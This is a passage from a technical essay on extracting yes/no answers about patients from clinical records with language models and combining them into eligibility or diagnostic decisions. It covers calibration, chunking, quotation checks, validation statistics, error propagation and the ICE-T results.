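If "yes" has a probability of 0.60, "no" has 0.20, and other tokens share the rest, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. A hard answer would be "yes", or 1. The probability distinguishes clear cases from marginal ones, and McInerney and colleagues' combiner predicted better with probabilities than with hard answers.

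However, the formula cannot represent "unknown". A value of 0.5 could come from a record that doesn't contain the answer or from two notes that contradict each other. The formula is also hard to apply to reasoning models, because they write out their reasoning before answering yes or no, so Saukkoriipi and colleagues left these models out of their tests of confidence.

Those tests concerned *calibration*, meaning that answers given with 75% confidence should be right about 75% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Two versions of Meta's Llama model had almost the same accuracy, 95.0% and 95.7%, but calibration errors of 0.039 and 0.123. At 95.7% accuracy, a gap of 12 points can only come from too little confidence. A doctor who reads "0.83" in a trace can't correct for that, although a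 trained combiner partly can.

A reviewer can check a "yes" against the record, but not a probability such as 0.83. Probabilities can also leak more information about the final label than a plain "yes" would. A reasonable compromise is to give the combiner yes-or-no answers and use the probabilities to pick out doubtful ones for a person to review.

### Whole records and chunks

McInerney and colleagues split each text into at most four chunks of up to 512 tokens. They asked every question of every chunk and kept the highest value for each question. This suits a question such as whether the patient has ever had a heart attack, because one mention anywhere in the record is enough.

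But taking the maximum also means that one false "yes" makes the final answer "yes", even if the model answers correctly for every other chunk. Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" for 2% of chunks that contain no evidence, and that these errors are independent. Then 8% of patients without the condition get a false "yes" if their records have four chunks each, and 33% do if their records have twenty.

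The language model in Libretto, the extraction tool described in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), at first returned findings for chunks that contained no evidence, so clinical researchers had to instruct it to return nothing in such cases. They found no way to count a patient's metastases across several notes, because no single chunk contains the total.

Taking the maximum is also wrong for some questions. When asking whether the patient currently has angina, a five-year-old note should not override last week's. When asking whether she speaks English, one mention of an interpreter should outweigh several chunks that only suggest she does. It is easier to ask whether the record mentions an interpreter, because a single "yes" is then enough and the maximum works again.

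Many current models can take in a whole record, which removes the need for these rules. Saukkoriipi and colleagues gave their models complete records of 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 96.4% on the shortest quarter of records to 93.8% on the longest, and length may not be the whole reason, since the quarters contained different patients. The accuracy of a Finnish-language model that could accept only 8,192 tokens fell from 92.6% to 6.2%. A hospital should therefore check that the record fits within the model's limit before it trusts any answer.

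A system can also choose documents for each question. In a pilot with three patients, Matheson and colleagues had the model list every document that might answer a question. Questions about history and risk factors had 89 candidates on average, and the model could answer from only 42% of them. Experienced registry staff then chose a fixed set of documents for each question. This removes much irrelevant text, but the model can't find a fact outside the set, so the trace should list the documents the model received.

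### Making the model quote

The prompt can require the model to quote the passage it bases each answer on. A short program then searches the record for that passage, ignoring differences in spacing and line breaks. If it finds a match, it stores the position so that a doctor can go straight to the passage. Otherwise, it rejects the answer or passes it to a person. Mukherjee and colleagues checked their models' quotations with this kind of automated matching.

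Some quotations fail the check only because the model has joined two genuine pieces of the source and dropped the words between them. This happened to about one quotation in eleven in *Every Edge Needs a Quote*. For example, if a note reads "The patient has a mother with diabetic retinopathy", the model might return "The patient has diabetic retinopathy", which changes the meaning. If at least 75% of a quotation's characters match the source but do not form one continuous passage, the system replaces the quotation with the full source text from the first matched piece to the last. Here, that would restore "a mother with". A further step, which is not given the model's quotation, then determines whom the passage is about.

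A quotation can be accurate and still not support the answer. Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, asked GPT-4 Turbo whether patients had lived in a care facility during the past year. They checked the quotations for 50 sampled notes and for 67 notes on which the model and the human reader disagreed, and all were accurate. In one wrong answer, the model quoted that the patient was "found by caregiver this am with some confusion" and treated the caregiver as evidence that the patient lived in a facility. Other false positives came from retirement homes for independent residents and from plans for a future placement.

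*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of quotations from clinical guidelines, distinguishes two ways a claim can go beyond its quotation. It can overstate a point in the quotation, as when one raised creatinine value becomes "chronic kidney disease". It can also add a point the quotation doesn't make, as when numb feet become "diabetic neuropathy" although nobody has established the cause. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) applies a similar test to legal citations. Its prompt has the model confirm that the quoted words are on the cited page, and then that the page supports the specific claim and doesn't just cover the same topic.

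The order within the reply also seems to matter. Goodman and colleagues' format put the yes or no before the supporting text, so the model had already answered when it chose a quotation. *CLAIMGATE* had its model restate the claim, quote the relevant text, and only then give a verdict. On 141 claims, the model gave 5 wrong verdicts this way and 13 when it gave the verdict directly. In ten of those 13, it called a true claim false, mostly where the claim contained a word such as "can't" or "only". Overall accuracy was the same, because the model more often answered that the texts did not cover the claim when it quoted first.

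When the answer is "no" because the record doesn't mention something, there is nothing to quote. Requiring quotations therefore exposes false positives far better than missed findings.

### How often single answers are right

Mukherjee and colleagues asked whether each patient had a given condition, without specifying whether past conditions counted. The highest F1 score among the 46 models was 72.5%, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71.8%. It found 66% of the conditions that the human readers had marked, and 79% of its "yes" answers agreed with theirs. These figures imply an accuracy of about 92%, which is high despite the missed conditions because only about 15% of the answers should have been "yes".

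The human labels may explain some of the errors. A medical student labelled the 180 notes from one hospital and a first-year radiology resident labelled the 200 from another, under a senior radiologist's supervision. The student recorded peptic ulcer disease in 4% of patients and the resident in 24%. The patients may have differed that much, or the labellers may have applied different standards. Nobody can tell which, because only one person labelled each note.

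Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, found much higher scores. They asked 12 models ten yes/no questions about interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lungs, using the latest clinic note of each of 100 patients. Every model answered every question ten times. Three lung specialists answered independently and then agreed on a consensus. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, matched that consensus 97.5% of the time, and the specialists averaged 96.2%. Seven of the 12 models did not differ significantly from the specialists. The specialists' score was inflated because they had helped set the consensus.

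The same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 93% here. One likely reason is the wording of the questions. Chen and colleagues found that simple questions worked poorly, so they added explicit rules, for example that an emergency room visit does not count as a hospital admission. They also told the model to follow the assessment and plan when sections of a note disagreed about the diagnosis. A separate study of mammography reports, *Implementing a Resource-Light and Low-Code Large Language Model System for Information Extraction*, tested the effect of wording more directly. Prompts that clearly explained the task raised its best model's score from 72.9% to 85.3%. Wording may account for only part of the difference, though, because Chen and colleagues also had specialist notes on a single subject and a more careful reference standard.

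They also asked gpt-oss-120b to choose among seven diagnoses in a single question, and it was 91.1% accurate. This is weak evidence in favour of narrow questions, because the researchers had not refined the longer question as they had the narrow ones.

Most models in these two studies date from 2024 or early 2025. Matheson and colleagues used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 for complex questions and the older Haiku 3.5 for simple ones. Two certified registry staff produced the reference answers for 25 patients and agreed on about 98% of them before discussion. The models matched the staff's consensus exactly in 87% of cases and partly in another 2%. The table shows how much the results varied by question.

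| Study | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | HIV infection (F1 100% for GPT and Claude, on 12 cases); hypertension (93%) | Drug abuse (F1 about 77% for GPT and Claude; 12% and 18% on average for Llama and Qwen) |
| Chen and colleagues | Sarcoidosis (nearly 100% accuracy for all but one model) | Worsening respiratory symptoms (generally 80% to 90%) |
| Matheson and colleagues | Diabetes, hypertension, sex (100% accuracy) | Past heart attack (68%); time of arrival (20%); reason for the procedure visit (12%) |
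| Saukkoriipi and colleagues | Side of the tumour, hormone receptor status | Whether drug treatment came before surgery (5% to 99%, depending on the model) |

Models do well when a doctor has stated the fact plainly, but worse when the answer depends on the order of events or when notes contradict each other. Chen and colleagues found notes that described an increased cough in one section and a "clinically stable" patient in another, often because someone had copied old text forward. The question about past heart attacks looks easy and is clearly necessary for the coronary disease criterion, so its low score is a reason for caution, although that score is based on no more than 25 patients.

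### Rewording and repetition

Saukkoriipi and colleagues asked language models each of 1,664 questions about 183 patients in two wordings with the same meaning. Llama 3.1 70B gave equivalent answers 97.3% of the time, and the weakest model 43.4%. On 16 questions (0.96%), Llama answered one wording correctly and made a clinically significant error on the other. These figures are probably optimistic because the prompts listed the permitted answers, which makes agreement easier. The researchers had also removed about one in eight questions because their oncologist answered them differently when asked again two months later.

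Repeating a prompt usually gives the same answer if the model's *temperature*, which controls randomness, is zero. Goodman and colleagues repeated their test on five consecutive days and found almost perfect agreement. In Chen and colleagues' study, repeated answers from models at temperature zero agreed nearly 100% of the time. The reasoning models ran at a fixed temperature of 1, and their agreement ranged from 93% to 100%, depending on the question. A hospital using a reasoning model like these can ask each question several times, take the majority answer and record the vote in the trace.

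Overall scores can hide these changes. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, three runs had similar overall performance, but any two of them agreed on only 95.1% to 96.6% of 408 labels. Newer models also change their answers. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* reports consistency between sessions of 86% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 93% to 95% for three others, including ChatGPT-5.2, on true-or-false questions about an inherited blood disorder. Those questions tested knowledge and involved no patient record, so the rates may differ in classification.

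### Validating each question

Published averages don't show whether a particular question works on a particular hospital's records, so the hospital has to test each question on records it did not use to refine the wording. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on psychiatric and other behavioural health notes, keeps separate sets of notes for development and final testing. Chen and colleagues also kept separate sets, but they refined their prompts on only ten notes and later judged that too few to reveal unusual cases.

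The size of the test set depends on two measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds, and *specificity* is the share of true "no" cases to which it answers "no". To estimate sensitivity to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the test needs about

1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

records whose true answer is "yes", where Se is the expected sensitivity. For an expected 90% and a margin of five points, that is 139 records. If one patient in five has the condition, the hospital has to label about 690 records to find them. At the rate of drug abuse in the n2c2 test set, 3 in 86, it would need nearly 4,000. It can instead pick out more of the likely cases, provided it corrects for this when it calculates the results. The formula for specificity is the same, with "no" records in place of "yes" records. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FACTEHR*, used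 a power calculation for these two measures when they planned their labelling. They chose 1,000 pairs of clinical texts and statements, plus 200 duplicates to measure agreement between annotators.

Two people should answer each question independently, under the same rules as the model and without seeing its answers, then resolve their disagreements by discussion. If they can't both read every record, they can share a subset. Goodman and colleagues did this with 50 notes at one site. At the other site, where each note had one reader, the model's "yes" answers appeared to be right only 52% of the time. The researchers reread the 41 apparent false positives and found that the human reader had been wrong in 35. Counting the model's answers in those 35 as correct would raise the figure to 93%. They left the official scores unchanged because they had not reread the notes on which the model and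 reader agreed.

Raw agreement between annotators is misleading when nearly every answer is "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each answer "no" 97% of the time would agree on 94% of records by chance. If they agree on 96%, κ is only about 0.31.

The hospital can then compare the model's answers with the consensus for each question. It should apply its default to "unknown" answers and report how many there were. Missing replies should count as errors. Mukherjee and colleagues tested one model that failed to give a usable reply 65% of the time, and its F1 score fell from 58.7% to 5.4% when they counted those failures as errors. Asking each question a second time, and also in different words, will show which answers are unstable.

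The figures below are illustrative and assume 400 records, with silence counting as "no".

| Sub-question | κ between annotators | True "yes" | Model "yes" among these | True "no" | Model "no" among these | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney damage | 0.90 | 80 | 72 | 320 | 304 | 90% | 95% |
| Retinopathy | 0.88 | 40 | 38 | 360 | 324 | 95% | 90% |
| Neuropathy | 0.52 | 100 | 60 | 300 | 294 | 60% | 98% |

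The kidney question works well, although its sensitivity is uncertain by about seven points either way because there are only 80 true cases. Of the retinopathy question's 74 "yes" answers, 36 are wrong, though the question otherwise looks good. Someone should read those 36 records. If most of them describe ordinary changes in eyesight, the question needs a narrower definition. The annotators often disagree about neuropathy, so the 60% is not yet a good measure of the model's performance. They need to decide whether tingling feet count without a diagnosis, and then label the records again.

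## Combining the answers into a decision

Even when a hospital knows how reliable each answer is, it still has to choose a combiner, and reasonable combiners can disagree about the same five answers. The table shows the results of four readable combiners for the diabetes patient from the first example. The answers about her were yes to any major complication, no to retinopathy, unknown to wounds or amputation, yes to kidney damage and no to neuropathy. The last column shows the result after a doctor corrects the kidney answer to no.

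| Combiner | Illustrative rule | Decision | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Met if the patient has at least one of the four kinds of damage | Met | Unknown, because the wounds question is open |
| Count with a threshold | Met if at least two of the five answers are yes | Met, with two | Not met, with one |
| Fitted weights | Met if the probability is above 0.5 | Met, at 0.73 | Not met, at 0.40 |
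| Question tree | Ask about kidneys, then nerves, then eyes; met at the first yes | Met after one question | Not met after three |

After the correction, three of the combiners return a firm "no", and only the written rule shows that somebody should still check the patient for wounds.

### Written rules and missing answers

A written rule suits decisions whose criteria are already on paper. Trial protocols usually have the same form, in which a patient is eligible if she meets all the inclusion criteria and none of the exclusion criteria:

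eligible = I₁ and I₂ and … and not E₁ and not E₂ and …

A programmer can copy the rule for combining answers from the protocol without any training data, and a doctor can follow every step. But the rule can go wrong when answers are missing. *OWL model of clinical trial eligibility criteria compatible with partially-known information* (Dameron, Besana and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with an invented prostate cancer trial. The trial takes men who have a prostate tumour without metastases, and excludes those who are over 70 or have diabetes. If a man's record doesn't mention diabetes, a program that must prove every condition cannot prove that he doesn't have it, so it rejects him even though he may well be eligible.

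Their system therefore has three outcomes. It rejects a patient if at least one criterion definitely fails, whatever else is missing. It accepts the patient if every criterion definitely holds. Otherwise it labels the patient potentially eligible and lists the missing facts. For example, a man with metastases is rejected even if nobody recorded whether he has diabetes. If he had no metastases, the same gap would leave him potentially eligible.

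The researchers tested this on 286 prostate cancer cases that specialists at the university hospital in Rennes had discussed at their weekly meetings. The form for each case had 65 fields, of which an average of 39.6 were unknown, and the most complete form was missing 22. For one trial, the system found 0 cases formally eligible, 34 potentially eligible and 252 ineligible. The specialists had judged six cases eligible, and all six were among the 34, so a rule that allowed only yes or no would have rejected them. For another trial, the system found no cases formally eligible and 149 potentially eligible, including all 30 that the specialists had chosen.

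So the system rejected patients safely, but only 6 of the 34 it selected were eligible. For five of the other 28, the disqualifying fact was in the patient's written report but missing from the database, so a language model that read the report might have found it.

The specialists also seemed to apply a criterion that was not in the protocol. They had passed over several men in the larger group because their Gleason score, a grade of how aggressive a prostate tumour looks, seemed too low. When Dameron and colleagues added a minimum score of 7, the number of candidates fell from 149 to 67, but the rule also excluded six of the 30 eligible men because they had a score of 6. The specialists tended to prefer higher scores but did not treat 7 as a strict minimum.

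The same treatment of unknowns works for the coronary disease criterion, which requires at least two of four conditions. The program counts twice, once with every unknown as "no" and once with every unknown as "yes". The patient meets the criterion if the lower count is at least two and fails it if the higher count is below two. A patient with one yes, one no and two unknowns has between one and three conditions, so the program leaves her case undecided. If it instead scored each unknown as 0.5, her total would be 2, and she would qualify because of two gaps in her record.

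### How errors travel through a rule

A written rule takes every answer at face value, so small error rates can add up. Suppose a trial has ten criteria that must all hold, and the model answers each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. A patient who meets all ten passes only if all ten answers are right:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A patient who fails exactly one criterion passes only if the model gets that one wrong and the other nine right:

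0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.03

The rule admits few ineligible patients but rejects 40% of the eligible ones. Each answer would have to be right about 99% of the time for 90% of eligible patients to pass. Even at 97.5%, the accuracy of the best model on the lung disease questions, 22% of them would fail.

A rule that needs only one "yes" has the same weakness as taking the highest answer across chunks. If each answer is 95% accurate, a patient with none of the four kinds of diabetic damage has a 19% chance of being counted as having a major complication.

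These figures change if the errors are correlated. Suppose 5% of records are so badly scanned that the model gets all ten answers wrong, and it makes no mistakes on the rest. Each answer is still 95% accurate, but an eligible patient now passes 95% of the time instead of 60%.

A halo effect is more dangerous. Suppose that 5% of records look favourable overall, so the model answers "yes" to every question about them, and that it is otherwise always right. A patient who fails five of the ten criteria would then pass one time in twenty, compared with about one in four million if the errors were independent.

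A hospital can distinguish these situations by counting the labelled validation records in which two particular answers are both wrong. Accuracy figures for single questions are not enough. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, both should be wrong in about one record out of 400. If both are wrong in ten out of 400, the errors are clearly related, and the hospital should not rely on the multiplication above.

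### Voting over several runs

Someone who runs the model several times can take the majority answer to each question and then apply the rule, or apply the rule to each run and take the majority verdict. The two methods can give opposite results, for example under a rule that a contract clause is unfair only if the consumer could not negotiate it and it creates a significant imbalance between the parties.

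| | Could not negotiate | Significant imbalance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | yes | yes | unfair |
| Run 2 | yes | no | not unfair |
| Run 3 | no | yes | not unfair |
| Majority | yes | yes | not unfair |

Combining the majority answers to each question makes the clause unfair, even though the majority verdict is that it is not. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because a panel of judges can split in the same way over the elements of a claim.

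Voting on the questions seems better for a traceable system, because the decision then follows from the answers in the trace. If the hospital votes on the verdict, it may have to tell a consumer that both conditions hold but she has still lost.

Taking a majority vote on each question can also reduce wrong rejections under a strict rule. In the example with ten criteria, voting across three independent runs would raise the accuracy of each answer from 95% to 99.3%, and an eligible patient's chance of passing from 60% to 93%. Voting only on the final verdict would raise that chance to just 65%. A patient who fails exactly one criterion would wrongly pass in 0.7% of cases with votes on the questions and 0.3% with votes on the verdict. In practice the gain will be much smaller, because runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

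### Fitted weights

For a prediction, the weight of each answer has to come from data or from somebody's judgment, because no definition sets it. Weights fitted to data can also help when a definition exists, because they give less influence to questions that the model answers badly.

The weights depend on the records used for fitting. Suppose that a new sample gives the five diabetes questions the weights 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 1.4 and 0.9, with a constant of −2.0. For the answer vector (1, 0, 0.5, 1, 0), the score is

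z = 1.2 × 1 + 1.0 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 1.4 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2.0 = 1.0

and the probability is about 0.73. If the doctor changes the kidney answer to no, the score falls to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40.

Each weight has the same effect whatever the other answers are. A "yes" on kidney damage, for example, always adds 1.4 to the score, which multiplies the odds by e^1.4, or about 4. The doctor can also check whether the unknown answer, on wounds, could change the decision. With the original kidney answer, a "yes" on wounds would give a probability of 0.80 and a "no" would give 0.65, so the patient meets the criterion either way and nobody needs to search the record for wounds. After the correction, a "yes" on wounds would raise the score to exactly 0 and the probability to the cut-off of 0.5, so the search becomes worthwhile.

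The model also answered "yes" to the general question about any major complication, and it may have done so because of the same supposed kidney damage. If so, that answer is wrong too, and correcting both lowers the probability to 0.17. The combiner has no information about this overlap, so a doctor who corrects one answer has to recheck the others that depend on the same fact.

A weighted sum can express rules such as "all of these", "any of these" and "at least two of these", but it cannot express some other simple rules. Suppose a trial admits patients who have either diabetes and kidney damage, or heart failure and a past heart attack. The weights of each pair must add up to at least the cut-off, so the four weights together must total at least twice the cut-off. But patients with only diabetes and heart failure must score below the cut-off, and so must patients with only kidney damage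 and a past heart attack, so the same four weights must total less than twice the cut-off. No set of weights can meet both requirements, but a written rule or a question tree can express the condition easily.

### The case for equal weights

When there are few labelled records, fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), argued that it is often better not to fit them at all. He used three measures to predict how teachers at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students: a standardised test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college.

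Predictions made with fitted weights had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings of students who were not in the fitting sample, compared with 0.48 for equal weights. The correlation for the admissions committee's own ratings was 0.19, though this figure is based on only 23 students.

According to Dawes, fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they do better than equal weights on new cases. That means 75 to 100 labelled records for five questions and 300 to 400 for twenty. The 202 training records of the trial-screening task meet this standard for five questions but may still be too few, because Dawes was writing about numerical outcomes, and a yes-or-no label carries less information when one answer is rare. If drug abuse is as rare in the training records as in the test set, only about seven of the 202 records would be positive for it, which is too few to learn five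 reliable weights.

Equal weighting requires each predictor to point in the same direction whatever the values of the others. A "yes" to "Does the patient need an interpreter?" is evidence against speaking English, so it must be subtracted from the sum. Whether the record states a language preference is not, on its own, evidence for or against speaking English, so equal weighting cannot use it.

Dawes also put the predictors on a common scale before adding them. If 3% of patients get a "yes" to one question and half get a "yes" to another, this step makes the rare "yes" count about three times as much. A plain count of "yes" answers gives both the same weight, so a hospital that uses one should test it separately instead of relying on Dawes's results.

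He argues that such simple formulas work because people are good at choosing and coding the relevant facts but bad at combining them. The most relevant evidence he describes is a study by Einhorn, in which specialists coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the coded features did predict survival.

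This is close to the idea behind a question set, because the same doctor supplied both the features and the verdict, and the features were more useful. A language model may have different weaknesses from a doctor, though. The regression also used fitted weights, so the study supports combining features by formula more than weighting them equally.

Dawes also reports that a linear model of an expert's own judgments usually predicts the outcome better than the expert does. In one study, 29 psychologists used personality tests to tell neurosis from psychosis, and 26 of them were less accurate than the models of their own judgments. The model applies the expert's usual policy without the day-to-day variation. A combiner trained on human verdicts might likewise be more accurate than the people who gave them, but the hospital could confirm this only by checking against an outcome such as survival.

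### Counting positives when the number of answers varies

Suppose a hospital asks the same question of every note in a patient's file and counts the "yes" answers. One patient has three notes and another has six, and each has two "yes" answers. Their counts are equal, but the first patient has one "no" and the second has four.

Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, works out how much this matters. Let α be the probability of a "yes" when the patient has the condition, β the probability of a "yes" when she does not, and π the share of patients who have it. If k of n notes get a "yes" and the errors are independent, the log-odds of the condition are

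log(π/(1 − π)) + k × log(α/β) + (n − k) × log((1 − α)/(1 − β))

In Wu's example, α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and π is 0.2. The starting value is −1.39, each "yes" adds 1.50 and each "no" subtracts 2.08. With two "yes" answers among three notes, the total is −0.46 and the probability is 0.39. With two "yes" answers among six notes, the total is about −6.7 and the probability is 0.001.

A fixed threshold of two positives therefore requires less evidence as the number of notes grows, which Wu calls count-scale drift. In the example, each additional note lowers the required evidence by 2.08. A more accurate language model can make a simple count worse, because its "no" answers are stronger evidence. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.05, each additional note lowers the required evidence by 2.94.

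The problem disappears if every patient has the same number of answers, as with a fixed question set in which every answer is yes or no. Unknown answers bring it back, because two positives and three negatives are weaker evidence than two positives and three unknowns. The problem also disappears if leaving a condition out of a note is not evidence about whether the patient has it. For example, a surgeon's note about a broken wrist would probably not mention the kidneys whether or not they were damaged. Nor is there a problem when the definition is itself a count, since a patient with two of the four coronary conditions meets that criterion even if the other two are clearly absent.

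Wu's remedy is to add up the terms in the formula instead of counting, with a separate α and β for each type of source, and to apply the threshold to the resulting probability. The same method can use separate rates for each question. An unknown answer then adds nothing to the sum, if the gap in the record is unrelated to the label.

For a fixed question set, this amounts to a logistic regression, and the formula gives the neutral value for "unknown" on the scale from 0 to 1. With the rates in Wu's example, that value is 0.58, close to the 0.5 used in ICE-T. But for a question where "yes" is strong evidence and "no" means little, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, the neutral value is 0.22, so scoring "unknown" as 0.5 would push the decision towards positive.

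Weights set by hand can also rank cases in the wrong order. Wu's own system searches recorded conversations for the reasons business deals succeed or fail. It gives each source a weight of 0, 0.3 or 1.0 and accepts a reason when the total reaches 1.0. Suppose two kinds of source both have a weight of 0.3, but the weaker kind has α = 0.55 and β = 0.35, while the better kind has α = 0.75 and β = 0.25. Four positives from the weaker kind total 1.2, so the system accepts the reason, although they multiply the odds by only about 6. Three positives from the better kind total 0.9, so the system doesn't accept the reason, although they multiply the odds by 27.

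Text copied forward from older notes is also a problem, because three copies of one statement should count as only one piece of evidence. Wu multiplies the evidence from a group of m related sources by 1/(1 + ρ(m − 1)), where ρ is the correlation between their answers. With three notes and a ρ of 0.5, each note counts half, so together they count as one and a half. Wu presents this as a rough correction that is exact only when the sources are fully independent or fully redundant.

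These results are derived mathematically. Wu's system still uses hand-set weights, and no experiment in the paper compares them with the remedy. The arithmetic is correct under its assumptions, but the size of the effect in a real hospital is unknown. Wu suggests grouping past decisions by number of sources and checking whether positive decisions are wrong more often when there are many sources. This test needs no new model calls, but it has to allow for the possibility that the condition is more or less common among patients with thick files.

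### Question trees

In a question tree, each answer determines the next question. A program can build such a tree from a fixed set of stored answers, but in *ACT*, Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the questions as the tree grows. They call the result an Agentic Classification Tree.

The program chooses questions that separate the two labels well. It measures this with Gini impurity, which for a group with a share p of positive documents is

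1 − p² − (1 − p)²

A group's impurity is 0 if all its documents have the same label and 0.5 if they are evenly split between two labels. Each question considered for the tree divides the documents into a "yes" group and a "no" group, and its score is the average impurity of the two groups, weighted by their size.

1. The program starts with a neutral question, asking whether the document belongs to the positive class, without telling the language model what the class is.
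2. The model answers for every training document, and the program calculates the impurity.
3. In each of the two groups, the model compares up to 50 documents that the question sorted correctly with up to 50 that it sorted wrongly, and describes what distinguishes them.
4. TextGrad, a method for improving prompts through written feedback, uses these descriptions to revise the question. After 10 or 20 rounds, the program keeps the version with the lowest impurity.
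5. The program repeats the process within each group until the group is nearly pure or the tree reaches its maximum depth, usually three or four questions. Each final group predicts its most common label.

In one of the five test tasks, the model read short descriptions of symptoms and had to tell tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis. In an example run, the neutral question had an impurity of 0.495. A question about severe symptoms such as coughing blood, weight loss or high fever lowered it to 0.470, and one about coughing blood alone lowered it to 0.468. These reductions are small, so the tree needs several questions.

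Across the five tasks and four small language models, the best version of the tree was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than DSPy, which also improves a single prompt automatically, and 5.1 points more accurate than TextGrad alone. Most of the gain over DSPy came from the tuberculosis task and from predicting which customers would leave a bank, and there was no gain on film reviews. The table shows the tuberculosis results, averaged over the four models for methods that use a language model.

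| Method | Accuracy on tuberculosis |
|---|---|
| Direct question with written reasoning | 62.3% |
| TextGrad | 64.4% |
| Tree built on concepts tagged by a language model | 64.7% |
| DSPy | 65.1% |
| Agentic Classification Tree | 72.8% |
| Tree built on single words | 78.8% |
| RuleFit (if-then rules based on words) | 80.2% |
| BERT, trained on the task | 90.3% |

The Agentic Classification Tree clearly beat the direct question, but two older methods based only on words did so by a wider margin. The symptom descriptions seem to use many stock phrases, which would favour those methods. However, their rules are less useful to a doctor. For example, one RuleFit condition is that the score for the word "nasal" is at most 0.238, which is easy to check but hard to discuss with a patient. The tree's accuracy also depends on the language model. It reached 82.3% with GPT-4.1 mini, the strongest of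 the four models, but this was still well below BERT.

A patient's path through a tree with a maximum depth of four had about three questions on average, so the trace is short, but an early mistake is hard to repair. A false answer sends the record down the wrong branch, whereas in a weighted sum other answers can outweigh it. If three answers are each right 95% of the time, at least one is wrong in 14% of cases. A doctor who corrects the first answer may also have to wait for a new decision, because the model has not yet answered the questions on the other branch.

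The questions themselves need checking. Grari and colleagues allow up to two uses of "and" or "or" per question, and their example about fever or coughing up blood breaks the rule that a question should concern one fact. The questions also depend on which categories the training data compares. Those in this example separate tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis and may work poorly for a patient with pneumonia.

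### Combiners that people cannot read

One of the combiners that Muric and colleagues tried was a random forest. A doctor using it can still check each answer against the record, but she can't follow how the answers lead to the decision.

With three possible answers per question, five questions give 243 combinations, which can be printed and checked, but twenty questions give about 3.5 billion. A reviewer can still test a single decision by changing one answer at a time, which takes only 40 recalculations, and noting which changes reverse the result. This misses reversals that need two changes at once, and it doesn't show whether the random forest handles other patients sensibly. If the training data contained a few unusual records, a "yes" on kidney damage might lower the predicted probability of a major complication for some combinations of answers. In a logistic regression, such an error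 would show up as a negative weight, but in a forest someone has to search for it.

A forest can learn rules that a weighted sum cannot express, such as the one satisfied by either of two pairs of conditions. With a handful of yes-or-no answers, a small tree can often learn the same rule and remain readable. A hospital considering a forest should first test whether a logistic regression or a small tree does about as well on records not used in training.

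## Testing the questions against a direct prompt

A question set takes more work than a direct prompt, because somebody has to write and check the questions, label records and fit a combiner. That work is easier to justify if it also makes the decisions more accurate. Muric and colleagues report better accuracy on 17 tasks with two language models, but much of their gain has other explanations.

### The ICE-T results

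Twelve of the tasks are criteria from the n2c2 trial-screening data. The researchers left out the thirteenth, a recent diagnosis of ketoacidosis, because no patient in the test set met it. The other five tasks cover tweets about Catalan independence, paragraphs about climate in company reports, sentences that may give health advice, cases before the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), and terms-of-service sentences that may be unfair. These five have between 400 and 1,145 test documents each, and the clinical tasks have 86 each.

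The researchers compared asking the model each five-question set with asking it only the direct question. The question sets raised average micro-F1 from 0.683 to 0.845 with GPT-3.5 and from 0.700 to 0.892 with GPT-4, and did not lower micro-F1 on any task. On 14 of the 17 tasks, GPT-3.5 with the question set did at least as well as the more capable GPT-4 with the direct question.

The gains were uneven. With GPT-4, the score for whether a patient speaks English rose from 0.233 to 0.965, while the score for health advice stayed at 0.846.

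### What a constant answer scores

Muric and colleagues chose micro-F1 because they consider it particularly useful when one label is rare. But when each document gets exactly one of two labels, micro-F1 equals accuracy, because every mistake is a false positive for one label and a false negative for the other. A program that always gives the common label can therefore score very well.

Macro-F1 makes such a program easy to spot. If the common label has a share *p* of the documents, the program's precision on that label is *p* and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Its F1 on the rare label is 0. The average of the two is

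macro-F1 = *p* / (1 + *p*)

In the creatinine task, 62 of the 86 test patients do not meet the criterion. Answering "not met" for everyone gives an accuracy of 62/86 = 0.721 and a macro-F1 of 0.721/1.721 = 0.419. ICE-T's published scores with GPT-3.5 are the same.

Six of the 17 GPT-3.5 results match the formula to three decimals: creatinine, alcohol abuse, making one's own medical decisions, climate, the ECtHR and unfair terms. The GPT-4 result for the ECtHR matches too. In these cases the combiner seems to have given every document the same label, whatever the language model answered. Micro-F1 still rose each time. For unfair terms with GPT-3.5, it went from 0.335 to 0.887, which the paper calls a dramatic increase.

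For tasks with a rare group, the published accuracy and macro-F1, combined with the group's size, also show how many of its members each method found. The counts below are for GPT-4.

| Rare group | Size | Direct question: found / false alarms | ICE-T: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol abuse | 3 | 3 / 18 | 1 / 1 |
| Drug abuse | 3 | 3 / 15 | 1 / 0 |
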